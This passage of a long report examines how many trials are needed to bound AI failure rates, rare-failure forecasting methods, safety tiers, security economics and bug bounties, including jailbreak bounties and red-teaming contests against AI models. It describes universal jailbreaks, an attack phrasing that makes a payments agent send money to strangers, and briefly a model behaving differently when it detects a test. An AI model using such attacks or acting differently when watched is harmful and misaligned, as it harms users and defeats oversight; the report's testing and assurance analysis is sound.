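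Most products can fail in more than one way, and the number of trials has to be calculated separately for each. Suppose the bank's chatbot from the earlier sections has 500,000 conversations a year. A wrong answer about a fee costs $20, a leaked account balance costs $5,000, and the bank tolerates losses of $50,000 a year from each. To show that losses are within those limits, the bank needs 600 clean trials for fee errors and 150,000 for leaks. The invented test in the previous section had only 5,000 trials. Even if all of them were independent and clean, they could not rule out one leak in about 1,700 conversations, which would cost $1.5 million a year. At five cents a trial, the missing 145,000 trials would cost $7,250, so in this case the bank can get much more evidence for little money.

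Changing the deployment is sometimes cheaper than testing it. If the payments agent may pay only invoices of up to $500 and must pass larger ones to a person, *L* falls to $500. Even with 100,000 small payments a year, the agent then needs only 1,500 clean trials, which cost $3,000. The firm has to pay people to approve the larger invoices. It also has to check that the agent cannot get round the limit, but the limit is a few lines of ordinary software that an engineer can read.

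### Why a clean count can overstate the evidence

Public test sets are too small to meet these numbers. The largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, too few even for the travel chatbot. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would get through 520 prompts with no failures 59% of the time. A model that fails once in a hundred would do so only 0.5% of the time, so Kaur considers such sets adequate for finding common failures, though they are far too small for rare ones.

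The number of prompts also overstates the number of independent trials, because test writers often produce many variations on one idea, and a model that handles the first will usually handle the rest. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of variations and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a family are. With families of 25 and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts count as about 880 independent trials. The travel company would need around 10,200 prompts, which raises its bill from $6,000 to about $20,400. The correction is only a first approximation, but similarity within families certainly increases the number of prompts needed.

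Repeating one prompt causes the same problem. To test Claude 2, a model from 2023, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 responses in all. The report on the model counted four prompts that had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, but it did not count the harmful responses themselves. Kaur points out that nobody can calculate the failure rate per response from those figures, although responses are what users receive.

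The number of trials also depends on how reliably failures are detected. If the scorer, usually another model, catches a share *d* of the failures, the tester needs 3/(*pd*) trials. A scorer that misses half of them doubles the payments test to 300,000 trials. False alarms also cost money, because an expert has to review each one. A scorer that wrongly flags one harmless payment in a thousand would produce about 150 false alarms in 150,000 trials.

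The 95% standard is a convention, and a more dangerous use may warrant a stricter one. Kaur derives the standard from how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one, and how likely the system seemed to be unsafe before the test. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To accept that the system's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the regulator needs 9,204 trials without a failure, about three times as many as the rule of three requires.

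### Evidence for failures too rare to count

Makers of flight-control software faced this difficulty decades before AI developers did. Life-critical systems were usually required to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted their earlier work on the subject. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software or over 300 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

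*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) observed that the most critical software usually came without a rigorous demonstration that it met its dependability target. The target was often at or beyond the limit of what engineers could achieve or, more commonly, demonstrate.

Testing the parts of a system separately may take far fewer trials. Suppose the biology assistant complies with one dangerous request in 100,000, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 100,000. If the two fail independently, the combined failure rate is one in 10 billion, which meets the target. Each part then needs only 300,000 trials without a failure, at a cost of $600,000 per part.

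But multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the two parts fail independently. A request in an obscure language or an odd code might get past both. If the filter misses one in a hundred of the dangerous answers that the model gives, the combined rate is one in 10 million, a thousand times too high. To show that the combined rate is low enough, the tester would have to collect 300,000 dangerous answers from the model and run the filter on them. At one such answer per 100,000 trials, that takes 30 billion trials, the same number as before. Aviation engineers had the same problem with programs that separate teams had written to do the same job, because the versions tended to fail on the same inputs.

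Evidence about why the failure cannot happen, or why it would do less harm, has to replace counting. For the biology assistant, specialists could show that the model lacks the knowledge for the hardest step even with its safeguards off. Engineers could show that it cannot reach the laboratory equipment or place an order without a person's approval. The developer could release the assistant first to a few hundred known researchers, which reduces both *N* and the chance of a malicious user. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) recommends this kind of direct evidence for critical software in general. The credibility of such evidence does not depend on whether the developer's working methods are effective.

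Skilled attacks provide evidence faster than random trials. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe system and once in ten against an acceptable one. Each failed campaign therefore divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, and three failed campaigns divide them by 729. A benchmark at a failure rate of one in 1,000 needs about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as one failed campaign.

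The figures are invented. A real tester would have to measure them by attacking one model known to be dangerous and another known to be acceptable. Developers often have suitable dangerous models but rarely publish how often their testers break them. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it includes, because an expert chooses each prompt based on the last answer. A ratio of 729 to 1 can justify much more confidence in the safeguards, but it is still far from one in 10 billion and cannot quantify the risk of a billion-dollar harm.

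### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Researchers have recently tried to get more information from small tests by recording how close each trial came to failing. Language models generate text partly at random, so a question that a model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. In an ordinary test, two questions can both be refused even though one is a thousand times more likely than the other to get a harmful answer.

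In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each question in a small test. They converted each chance *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score higher. The points often lie close to a straight line, which can be extended to forecast the score of the most dangerous question in a much larger set.

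The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. In a wider range of settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst question were that close, and 34% were too low. A tenfold error in *p* causes a tenfold error in expected loss, so a buyer should leave a wide margin around such a forecast.

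Asking a model each question only once can miss most of the questions it would sometimes answer harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when each was asked once. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

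Sampling on that scale is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal signals to make a less safe version, collect harmful answers from it, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and can estimate a chance of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. A similar saving would reduce the payments agent's $300,000 to between $15,000 and $30,000. Nobody has shown that the saving would carry over to that agent. The method estimates the risk of one question at a time, and it was tested on text answers, not long tasks with tools. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside tester may not get.

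Forecasts fail when the small test lacks the kind of input that causes the worst failures. If that kind is rare and behaves differently from common inputs, more calculation on the common ones will not reveal it. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompts was too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60.

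Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split the training inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use, and train the model so that the forecast from the test set matches the results in the large set. This reduced the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 to 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret and in a simple maze with rare traps, without making the worst failures more likely. The method could one day let a developer offer testers a model that is cheaper to check, but results from such simple settings are far from showing that it would.

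These methods can't yet cover the biology assistant. Forecasting from a million trials to 30 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 30,000, and Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over a factor of at most 1,000.

### Ordinary users and attackers

All this arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble real use. A clean result bounds the failure rate for the kinds of questions the tester asked, and it proves nothing about customers' questions unless they are similar. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. The real queries come mostly from ordinary users, so the gap does not show that the test prompts differ from real attacks. No large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

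The travel company can largely solve this problem by drawing its test cases from the logs of a small public trial. Like the bank, it should test its whole product. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that most AI red teaming concentrates on the model and overlooks failures that arise between the model, the software around it and its users. It adds that users and threats keep changing, so no test before release can anticipate everything.

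Attackers break the assumption that test inputs resemble those in real use, and better sampling cannot fix this, because attackers search for inputs that fail and then reuse them. Suppose one phrasing in 10 million makes the payments agent send money to a stranger, an average failure rate well within the limit of one in 50,000. Ordinary customers would use that phrasing about once a century, and 150,000 random trials would have a 1.5% chance of finding it. An attacker who found it could use it a hundred times in an afternoon and steal $5 million.

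For deliberate attacks, a buyer should ask how much effort it takes to find a working attack and how much an attacker would gain from it. If a single attack is worth $5 million to a criminal, a week of failed attempts by two testers is weak evidence of security, however many automated prompts they sent. The payments firm needs the random trials to test for accidents and a separate budget of expert days to test for attacks. It can also reduce what an attacker gains, for example by freezing payments after the third unusual one.

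### How much is worth spending

The formula for *n* gives the number of trials that supports a claim, but not whether the claim is worth its price. Economists of computer security have studied a similar question since Gordon and Loeb's model of 2002. In their model, a firm has a chance *v* of a breach that would cost it λ, so its expected loss is *v*λ. Spending *z* on security reduces the chance to *S*(*z*). The firm chooses *z* to maximise

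[*v* − *S*(*z*)]λ − *z*,

which is the loss avoided minus the money spent. It should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb examined two families of functions for *S*. In one, *S*(*z*) = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, where α and β describe how well the spending works. The best amount to spend is then at most (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1) of the expected loss. This limit is 25% when β is 1 and rises towards 1/e, about 37%, as β grows. The other family also has a ceiling of 1/e. In both families, a firm with an expected loss of $1 million should spend no more than about $370,000 to prevent it.

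The ceiling holds more generally if each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. If *h* is the share removed by the last dollar, then *S*(*z*) is at most *v* × e^(−*hz*), because earlier dollars removed at least that share. At the best level of spending, the last dollar saves one dollar, so *h* × *S*(*z*) × λ = 1. Multiplying both sides by *z* shows that *z* is at most *v*λ × *hz* × e^(−*hz*). Since *hz* × e^(−*hz*) is never larger than 1/e, *z* is at most *v*λ/e.

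The 37% ceiling can fail when spending does not follow that pattern. Suppose a system has ten separate flaws, each of which accounts for $100,000 of expected loss and costs $90,000 to find and repair. The firm should fix all ten, spending $900,000, or 90% of its expected loss. Each repair removes a larger share of the remaining risk, from a tenth for the first to all of it for the last. Or suppose that testing achieves nothing until the firm has paid $600,000 for a secure facility and specialists, and then reduces an expected loss of $1 million to $100,000. The firm should spend the $600,000, or 60% of its expected loss. Tests of dangerous capabilities have high fixed costs of this kind, so a developer cannot cite the 37% ceiling as a reason to stop.

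The ceiling is still a useful check for ordinary products. If the untested payments agent fails once in 5,000 payments, its expected loss is $1 million a year. The $300,000 test is below the ceiling but leaves only about $70,000 for repairs that year, and a test reduces losses only if someone acts on the result. The firm might do better with the $500 payment limit.

### Whose loss counts

A firm that works out *L* from its own accounts will leave out losses that fall on other people. Suppose a wrong answer from the travel chatbot costs the company a $20 refund and the customer a further $80. If the company counts only its own $20, it needs 600 clean trials instead of 3,000.

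Bankruptcy also leads companies to test too little for large harms. A company with $50 million in assets can lose at most $50 million, even if its biology assistant does $1 billion of damage. If it counts only its own losses, it needs 1.5 billion trials, a twentieth of the 30 billion it would need if it counted all the damage. Neither number is feasible, but the company would also undervalue every other precaution by the same factor.

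The loss is further divided between the model's developer and the firms that build on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a paper from the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, models this division. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first chooses how much to spend on making the model safer. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its fee, decides how much to spend on safety itself, and competes for customers. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and the provider bears none directly.

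In the model, safety spending pays for data and training, and red teaming is one way to collect the data. More data reduces the cost of accidents, with diminishing returns. The formula for this is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's. The provider's spending helps every firm, though its data suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data does. When the provider spends more, the firms spend less, but the total level of safety does not fall.

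Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because an improvement to the model benefits all its customers but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. The firms would be willing to pay for more safety if they negotiated together, but each negotiates separately.

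Under Tsoy's formulas, a provider that charges subscription fees invests φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) of the amount that would maximise joint profit, as long as the firms also do some safety work of their own. φ is the provider's share of bargaining power, and ρ describes how well its data transfers to the firms' tasks. If both are one half, the provider invests a quarter of the jointly optimal amount.

Making the provider liable does not always close the gap. In an extension of the model where the provider charges per token, dividing existing liability differently changes nothing, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. Adding new liability increases safety spending if that spending can prevent most of the accidents the liability covers. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business less profitable and can reduce safety spending. In the model, a minimum safety standard never lowers overall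 safety, but a very strict one could drive the provider or its customers out of the market.

Tsoy's model covers smaller errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more training data. It excludes catastrophic risks, so it applies to the travel chatbot but not to the biology assistant. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and can design effective audits. If audits are superficial, a minimum standard will raise safety by less than the model predicts.

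### Turning sensitivity into tiers

Few buyers will want to estimate *N*, *L* and *B* for every product, and a regulator could not check thousands of such estimates. Other industries group uses into tiers. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). A level applies to one protective function, such as the automatic shutdown of a pump, not to the whole plant.

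The choice of level follows the same logic as *p* = *B*/(*N* × *L*). Suppose a tank would overflow dangerously once in ten years without protection, and the operator will accept one such accident in 20,000 years. The shutdown may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it has to act, which puts it in SIL 3. The table gives the standard's limits for functions that act only occasionally and for those that work continuously. It also shows how much failure-free testing the rule of three requires at the least strict end of each level.

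| Level | Failures when needed | Clean trials | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous work | Clean running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 3,400 years |
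| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 34,000 years |

The right-hand column shows why the standard cannot rely on counting. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while another part says that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A SIL therefore also determines which methods of design, analysis and review engineers should use. Higher levels call for more demanding methods, and a buyer has to trust that these make failures rarer.

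A similar scheme for AI would need to define one use, because a payments agent might take 40 steps to settle one invoice. It would also need to define failure for each kind of harm and include losses to customers and bystanders in *L*. It would have to specify where the trials come from, how the tester scores them, and how much additional testing by expert attackers each tier requires. These tiers would grade the harm at stake. They differ from the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, which grade confidence in an audit, and from the levels in Common Criteria, a certification scheme for secure computer products.

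The reports would also have to improve. Across nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials, and no information on how strongly the trials depended on each other. A tier that requires 3,000 independent trials is of little use if readers cannot tell from the report how many independent trials were run.

Suppose an AI scheme had tiers that each spanned a factor of ten in failure rate, like the SILs, and required enough trials to show the lowest rate in the system's tier. The travel chatbot, at one failure in 1,000, would need 3,000 trials. The payments agent, at one in 50,000, would fall in the tier that ends at one in 100,000. It would need 300,000 trials for $600,000, twice what it would need without the tiers. Anything stricter would need the other kinds of evidence, however many trials were run.

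Such steps are simple to administer, but they give firms a reason to argue about the inputs. If the payments firm could persuade the scheme's administrators that an average failure costs $10,000 instead of $50,000, it would move down a tier and its bill would fall from $600,000 to $60,000. Somebody other than the firm should therefore check the figures for *N* and *L*, both at the start and whenever the product gains users or new powers. An agent that starts with 10,000 small payments a year may handle millions of large ones two years later, while still relying on the original test.

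## Paying only for failures found: bounties, contests and auctions

A buyer who fears deliberate attacks needs to know how much work it takes to find one that succeeds. Paying only when someone reports a valid failure can put a price on that work, whereas a tester on a fixed fee or day rate earns the same even if they find nothing. Companies call a payment for a reported failure a bounty and often offer it to anyone who qualifies. A contest offers prizes for a limited time, and in an auction the reward changes until somebody accepts it. Software companies have paid bounties for years, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary computer security.

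### The reward as a measure of security

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. Cryptographers already judged codes by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them. Schechter wanted a similar measure for ordinary software because customers could not tell which products were secure, so companies gained little by making their products more secure.

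Offers of money can set upper and lower bounds on the cost of breaking a product. If a company pays $5,000 for a flaw in a rival's product, a criminal could have bought it for the same amount, so breaking that product costs at most $5,000. For its own product, the company offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking the product costs at least the amount of the reward.

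A high fixed reward overpays for easy flaws, so Schechter suggested starting the reward low and raising it. The fuller design in his *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002) also resets the reward to its starting level after each valid report.

Suppose the bank from the earlier sections offers a reward for any way of making its chatbot reveal another customer's balance. The reward starts at $500 and rises by $100 a day. One freelance tester would need $1,500 worth of work to find a particular leak, and a second would need $2,200 worth. The first tester would like to wait for a higher reward, but from day 17, when the reward reaches $2,200, the second may report the leak first. The first tester reports it on day 12 and earns $1,700. The bank repairs the leak and the reward drops to $500. The next leak is harder to find, and nobody reports it until the reward reaches $4,000, 35 days later. After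 that repair, the reward climbs for 95 days to $10,000 without a report.

The bank has paid $5,700 for two leaks, compared with the $20,000 it would have paid at a fixed reward of $10,000 per leak. It also has some evidence that a leak now costs about $10,000 to find. But the process took 142 days, and the evidence applies only to the version of the chatbot that people were attacking. If the reward rose by $1,000 a day, it would pass $10,000 in ten days, but ten days without a reported leak are much weaker evidence than 95.

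The bank should also compare its $10,000 with what an attacker could gain from all its customers' balances, because an attack on a language model often works on every copy. Schechter observes that a $1,000 cost protects $100 from a thief only if the thief cannot spread that cost over ten or more thefts.

### The auction and its rivals

In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) recognised this scheme as a Dutch auction in reverse. In a Dutch auction, the seller starts with a high price and lowers it until a buyer accepts, whereas here a single buyer starts with a low price and raises it until a seller accepts. Auction theory suggests that the main practical dangers are that too few people will take part and that participants will collude.

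Few testers may take part because they have to spend unpaid time learning the product before they can find anything. Ozment therefore recommends a high reward in the early rounds, public credit for finders, and a commitment to keep the auction open for a minimum time or until testers have claimed a minimum sum. A trusted third party would hold the money, check the reports and pay the finders. Otherwise the company could accept a report and then claim it already knew about the flaw.

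Testers could collude by holding back their reports until the reward is high. Ozment would keep the number of testers secret, so that a colluding group could not rule out rivals. An employee could also plant a flaw and split the reward with an outside tester. The company could plant one too and have a friend report it, to bring down a reward that has grown too large. Ozment thinks the company would usually avoid this to protect its reputation, since every reported flaw makes the product look worse.

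A rising reward saves money only if testers fear that someone else will find the same flaw. If a system has so many flaws that two testers rarely find the same one, each can safely wait for the reward to rise before reporting it.

*Vulnerability markets* (2005), a Chaos Computer Club outline of a lecture by the security researcher Rainer Böhme, compares auctions with three other arrangements. In a sharing circle, members pay for early warning of flaws, which protects them but gives outsiders no measure of security. An insurance premium reflects the insurer's estimate of the risk. The third arrangement is a derivative, a contract that pays out if a stated kind of flaw comes to light by a given date. If a contract that would pay $100 trades at $15, traders put the chance at about 15%. Unlike an auction, this market provides an estimate even when nobody is reporting flaws. However, someone who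 finds a flaw can buy contracts cheaply and then publish the flaw, leaving the developer no time to fix it.

### What an unclaimed reward shows

Schechter's lower bound assumes that anyone who could find a flaw for less than the reward will do so and report it. This assumption often fails because people weigh the reward against their chance of winning it. Suppose ten equally skilled testers compete for a single $25,000 prize. If one of them is certain to succeed, the prize is worth an average of $2,500 to each, or less than two days' work at $1,500 a day. If there is a 20% chance that anybody succeeds, it is worth $500, or a third of a day's work. A strong safeguard therefore attracts less of the searching needed to confirm that it is strong, unless people search for reasons other than money.

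Experts may also earn more elsewhere, and some finders sell or use what they find. A working attack on the payments agent in the previous section could bring a criminal $5 million. Ignoring the risk of prison, a $50,000 reward is worth more to the criminal only if they expect less than a 1% chance of keeping the money. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that exploit brokers, who buy flaws and may resell them to attackers, tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties do, though for a much narrower range of flaws. Ozment suggests withholding part of the reward if anyone exploits the flaw before it is repaired, but this deters the finder from reselling the flaw only if the withheld part exceeds the resale price.

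Other finders stay silent because they fear legal trouble. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites a survey of 1,698 leading hackers on HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. Nearly a quarter had left a flaw unreported because the company concerned had no policy protecting people who report flaws.

The first section's formula for a clean report also applies when nobody claims a bounty. The chance *d* that a bounty reveals an existing flaw is the chance that a capable person looks, times the chance that they find it, times the chance that they report it. With invented values of 50%, 60% and 90%, *d* is 27%. If 30% of such chatbots have a serious flaw, an unclaimed reward lowers the estimated chance that this one does only to 24%. A popular bounty might raise the first two values to 95% and 80%, in which case the estimate falls to 12%. A clean report from the thorough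 tester in the first section lowered it to 4%. An unclaimed reward is therefore weak evidence of safety without some record of who searched and for how long.

### Whether higher rewards buy more findings

The elasticity of bug reports with respect to bounties is the percentage change in reports for a 1% change in the bounty. Sridhar and Ng estimated it from HackerOne's records for August 2014 to January 2020, which contain over 3,800 monthly observations and more than 50,000 valid reports. They related each programme's monthly number of valid reports to the logarithm of its average bounty, controlling for the programme's age, speed of repair and other features. Their main estimate of the coefficient is 0.79, and the median programme received four valid reports a month, so the elasticity there is 0.79/4, or about 0.2.

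At that elasticity, extra reports are expensive. If a programme that receives four reports a month doubles the median bounty of $367, it gains about half a report a month but also pays the higher bounty for the four it would have received anyway. Its monthly bill rises from about $1,470 to $3,340, so the extra half-report costs nearly $1,900.

Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low, because they could not control for how serious each flaw was. Serious flaws earn more and are harder to find, so a month with few reports may have a high average bounty simply because the flaws found were serious. Their corrections for reverse causation cover repair times and the arrival of new programmes, but not the bounty itself.

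Google provides a cleaner test because its rewards changed on a known date. In July 2024 it raised the maximum for its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least sensitive unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the months before and after, using 957 distinct flaws reported in 2023 and 2024. They found an elasticity of 0.21 for all flaws together (95% interval 0.09 to 0.45), close to the HackerOne figure.

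The response was much larger for the most sensitive products. Reports on these rose from one every three months to more than three a month, while the average payment rose by 124%. The estimated elasticity is 7.2, but the interval is wide, from 2.2 to 32, because the estimate is based on about six flaws before the change and 20 after it. Each additional flaw cost Google roughly $17,600 in rewards. This is close to the new average payment of $16,626 because so few flaws were being reported before the change that paying more for those added little.

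The number of newcomers hardly changed. The increase came from a small group of very productive new researchers and from experienced ones who turned to more valuable targets. Some of the new researchers may have left other companies' programmes, in which case part of Google's gain came at those companies' expense. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared but the increase in high-value flaws remained.

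An AI developer with a limited budget should therefore raise the reward for the failures it fears most and leave the other rewards unchanged. The elasticities may not carry over, since both studies measured human hackers before AI tools for finding flaws became common. These tools make flaws easier to find, so a system that nobody breaks for a given reward this year may be too easy to break next year.

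### Bounties and contests for AI models

OpenAI's biology bounties pay for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. The table shows how the offer changed.

| Opened | Scope | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | One prompt that gets answers to all ten questions | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop program | One prompt that gets answers to all five questions | $25,000 |
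| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts. OpenAI could also pay smaller sums for partial success, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) repeated that offer. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (OpenAI, 2025) invited applications from people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, so these are not the open bounties Schechter had in mind. OpenAI made the programme permanent but private in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

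Outsiders can't easily tell why OpenAI doubled the reward. It may have done so because nobody could win $25,000, because too few good people applied, or because a jailbreak of a more capable model would do more harm. Only the first reason would suggest that the safeguards had become harder to break.

In Anthropic's first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype safeguard for up to $15,000, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version, designed to refuse fewer harmless requests, to the public for a week. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Because the versions differed, the change in results cannot be attributed to the larger crowd alone. The payout came to about $15 an hour. Consultants at $1,500 a day would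 have cost nearly $700,000 for the same hours, though many entrants were presumably less skilled.

Gray Swan, which runs public online red-teaming contests, held one in spring 2025 with Britain's AI Security Institute. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents for about $170,000 in prizes, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. That is less than $3 per success, but many successes must have been variations on the same idea, so the number of distinct flaws was far smaller. Mozilla's 0din works more like a broker, buying flaws in several companies' models. When it launched in 2024, it offered $500 to $15,000 per flaw, depending on severity.

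Ordinary bounty programmes have also begun to accept reports of AI flaws. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) counts 1,121 programmes that covered AI or received a valid AI report in the year to June 2025, up 270%. Valid AI reports rose by 210% and total rewards for them by 339%, so the average reward rose by about 40%, while the number of valid reports per programme fell by about a sixth. Security problems such as exposed connections made up 65% of the growth in reports, and safety problems such as unethical uses made up 35%.

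### Bounties compared with hired testers

A hired tester works through an agreed list and can report which parts of a system passed. Bounty hunters choose their own targets and usually leave no record of failed attempts, unless they work on a platform that logs them. Their successes also cannot be used to estimate the failure rates discussed in the previous section, because hunters report the prompts that worked rather than a fair sample of those they tried.

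Bounties also suit rare, serious failures better than common, minor ones. The travel chatbot in that section could fail once in 1,000 conversations and still be acceptable. At a million conversations a year, it would fail 1,000 times. Paying a $500 bounty for each failure would cost $500,000, but the failures would cause $100,000 in losses.

Many hunters duplicate each other's work, and usually only the first to report a flaw earns anything. The buyer doesn't pay for the others' time, but hunters who lose too often will leave. Sridhar and Ng point out that slow repairs increase duplication, because a flaw stays open for others to find. The buyer must also sort the reports. Public programmes on HackerOne attracted 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones, but about ten times as many invalid reports. Sridhar and Ng also cite an average yearly cost of $85,000 for 156 distinct flaws, or $545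 each, excluding platform fees and staff time for sorting.

A developer can let a few hired testers see an unreleased model or its internal workings, but it would rarely show these to hundreds of strangers. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Doubles Biosecurity Bug Bounty to $50K Amid AI Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the entrants to its biosecurity bounty and makes them sign a non-disclosure agreement. This secrecy is reasonable for biology, but it limits the public credit hunters can get for their work. Sridhar and Ng report that companies get far more attention from hackers once they start publishing the flaws found, because hackers want the credit. A secret programme probably has to offer more money to attract the same people.

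Paying for results also requires results that a judge can check. A leaked bank balance is easy to verify. OpenAI's fixed questions make jailbreaks easier to judge, although an expert may still have to decide whether an answer is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. But one conversation cannot prove that a chatbot gives worse loan advice to one group of customers, or that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Hunters will neglect such harms if they cannot prove them, so the buyer has to pay someone for the time spent looking for them.

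Schneier, in *Bug Bounties Are Not Security*, calls bounties a reasonable addition to hired analysts and testers, but no substitute. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* is more favourable, and ranks them above built-in security testing and government purchases of flaws as a way to get flaws found and disclosed. Schneier's view fits AI safety better, because many AI harms are hard to prove in a single report. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes research with economists at MIT and Harvard, argues that paying for better search tools uses up attackers' stock of unknown flaws more efficiently than raising rewards does.

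### A bounty after certification

A bounty can also test a certifier's work. For example, a certifier could test the bank's chatbot, report that it found no way to make the chatbot leak a balance, and then open a six-month bounty for anyone who can find one. Ozment's design has a similar stage after release, in which the company sets the starting reward at the level of security it promises customers and keeps the offer open.

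The certifier should have to pay when somebody wins the reward, but a modest reward is too small to change its behaviour. Take the two testers from the first section, one who finds nine flaws in ten and one who finds two in ten, and assume the bank repairs whatever they find. If 30% of chatbots start with a serious flaw, 3% still have one after the thorough test and 24% after the light test. Suppose hunters find half of the remaining flaws. The thorough certifier then pays on 1.5% of its certificates and the light one on 12%, a difference of 10.5 percentage points.

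If light work saves six expert days at $1,500 each, or $9,000, but raises the chance of having to pay a hunter by 10.5 percentage points, thorough work is cheaper only when the payment exceeds about $86,000 ($9,000/0.105). A $10,000 bounty would cost the light certifier an average of only about $1,050 more per certificate. The certifier could instead deposit $86,000 and forfeit all of it when a hunter wins, with perhaps $20,000 going to the finder and the rest to a fund for further testing. Paying the finder much less than the forfeit also makes it less profitable for a certifier's employee to hide a flaw and have a friend report it.

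A public register of successful claims would add to the pressure on certifiers to be thorough. Over 40 certificates, the light certifier has an 87% chance of at least three successful claims, and the thorough one has about a 2% chance. A single claim is weak evidence of light testing, since even the thorough certifier will occasionally miss something. Seeded flaws could distinguish the two certifiers sooner, but a bounty may also expose kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

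Hunters need a frozen copy of the certified version to attack, or the certifier can blame any flaw on a later update. The copy needs dummy accounts in place of real ones. The certificate must state in advance which failures count, and someone independent of both the bank and the certifier should settle disputes. The certifier should also publish how many people took part and for how long, because otherwise it could keep its deposit by not advertising the bounty. Ozment wanted the number of testers kept secret to prevent collusion, but the certifier can release it once the bounty closes.

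## Why a tester paid by the tested company may test lightly

A tester paid by the company it tests saves money by doing less, and may lose the client by finding too much. Few testers post a deposit that they would forfeit for missing a flaw. Apart from conscience, only the chance that somebody will later show how little they did deters them from testing lightly.

### The tester's choice

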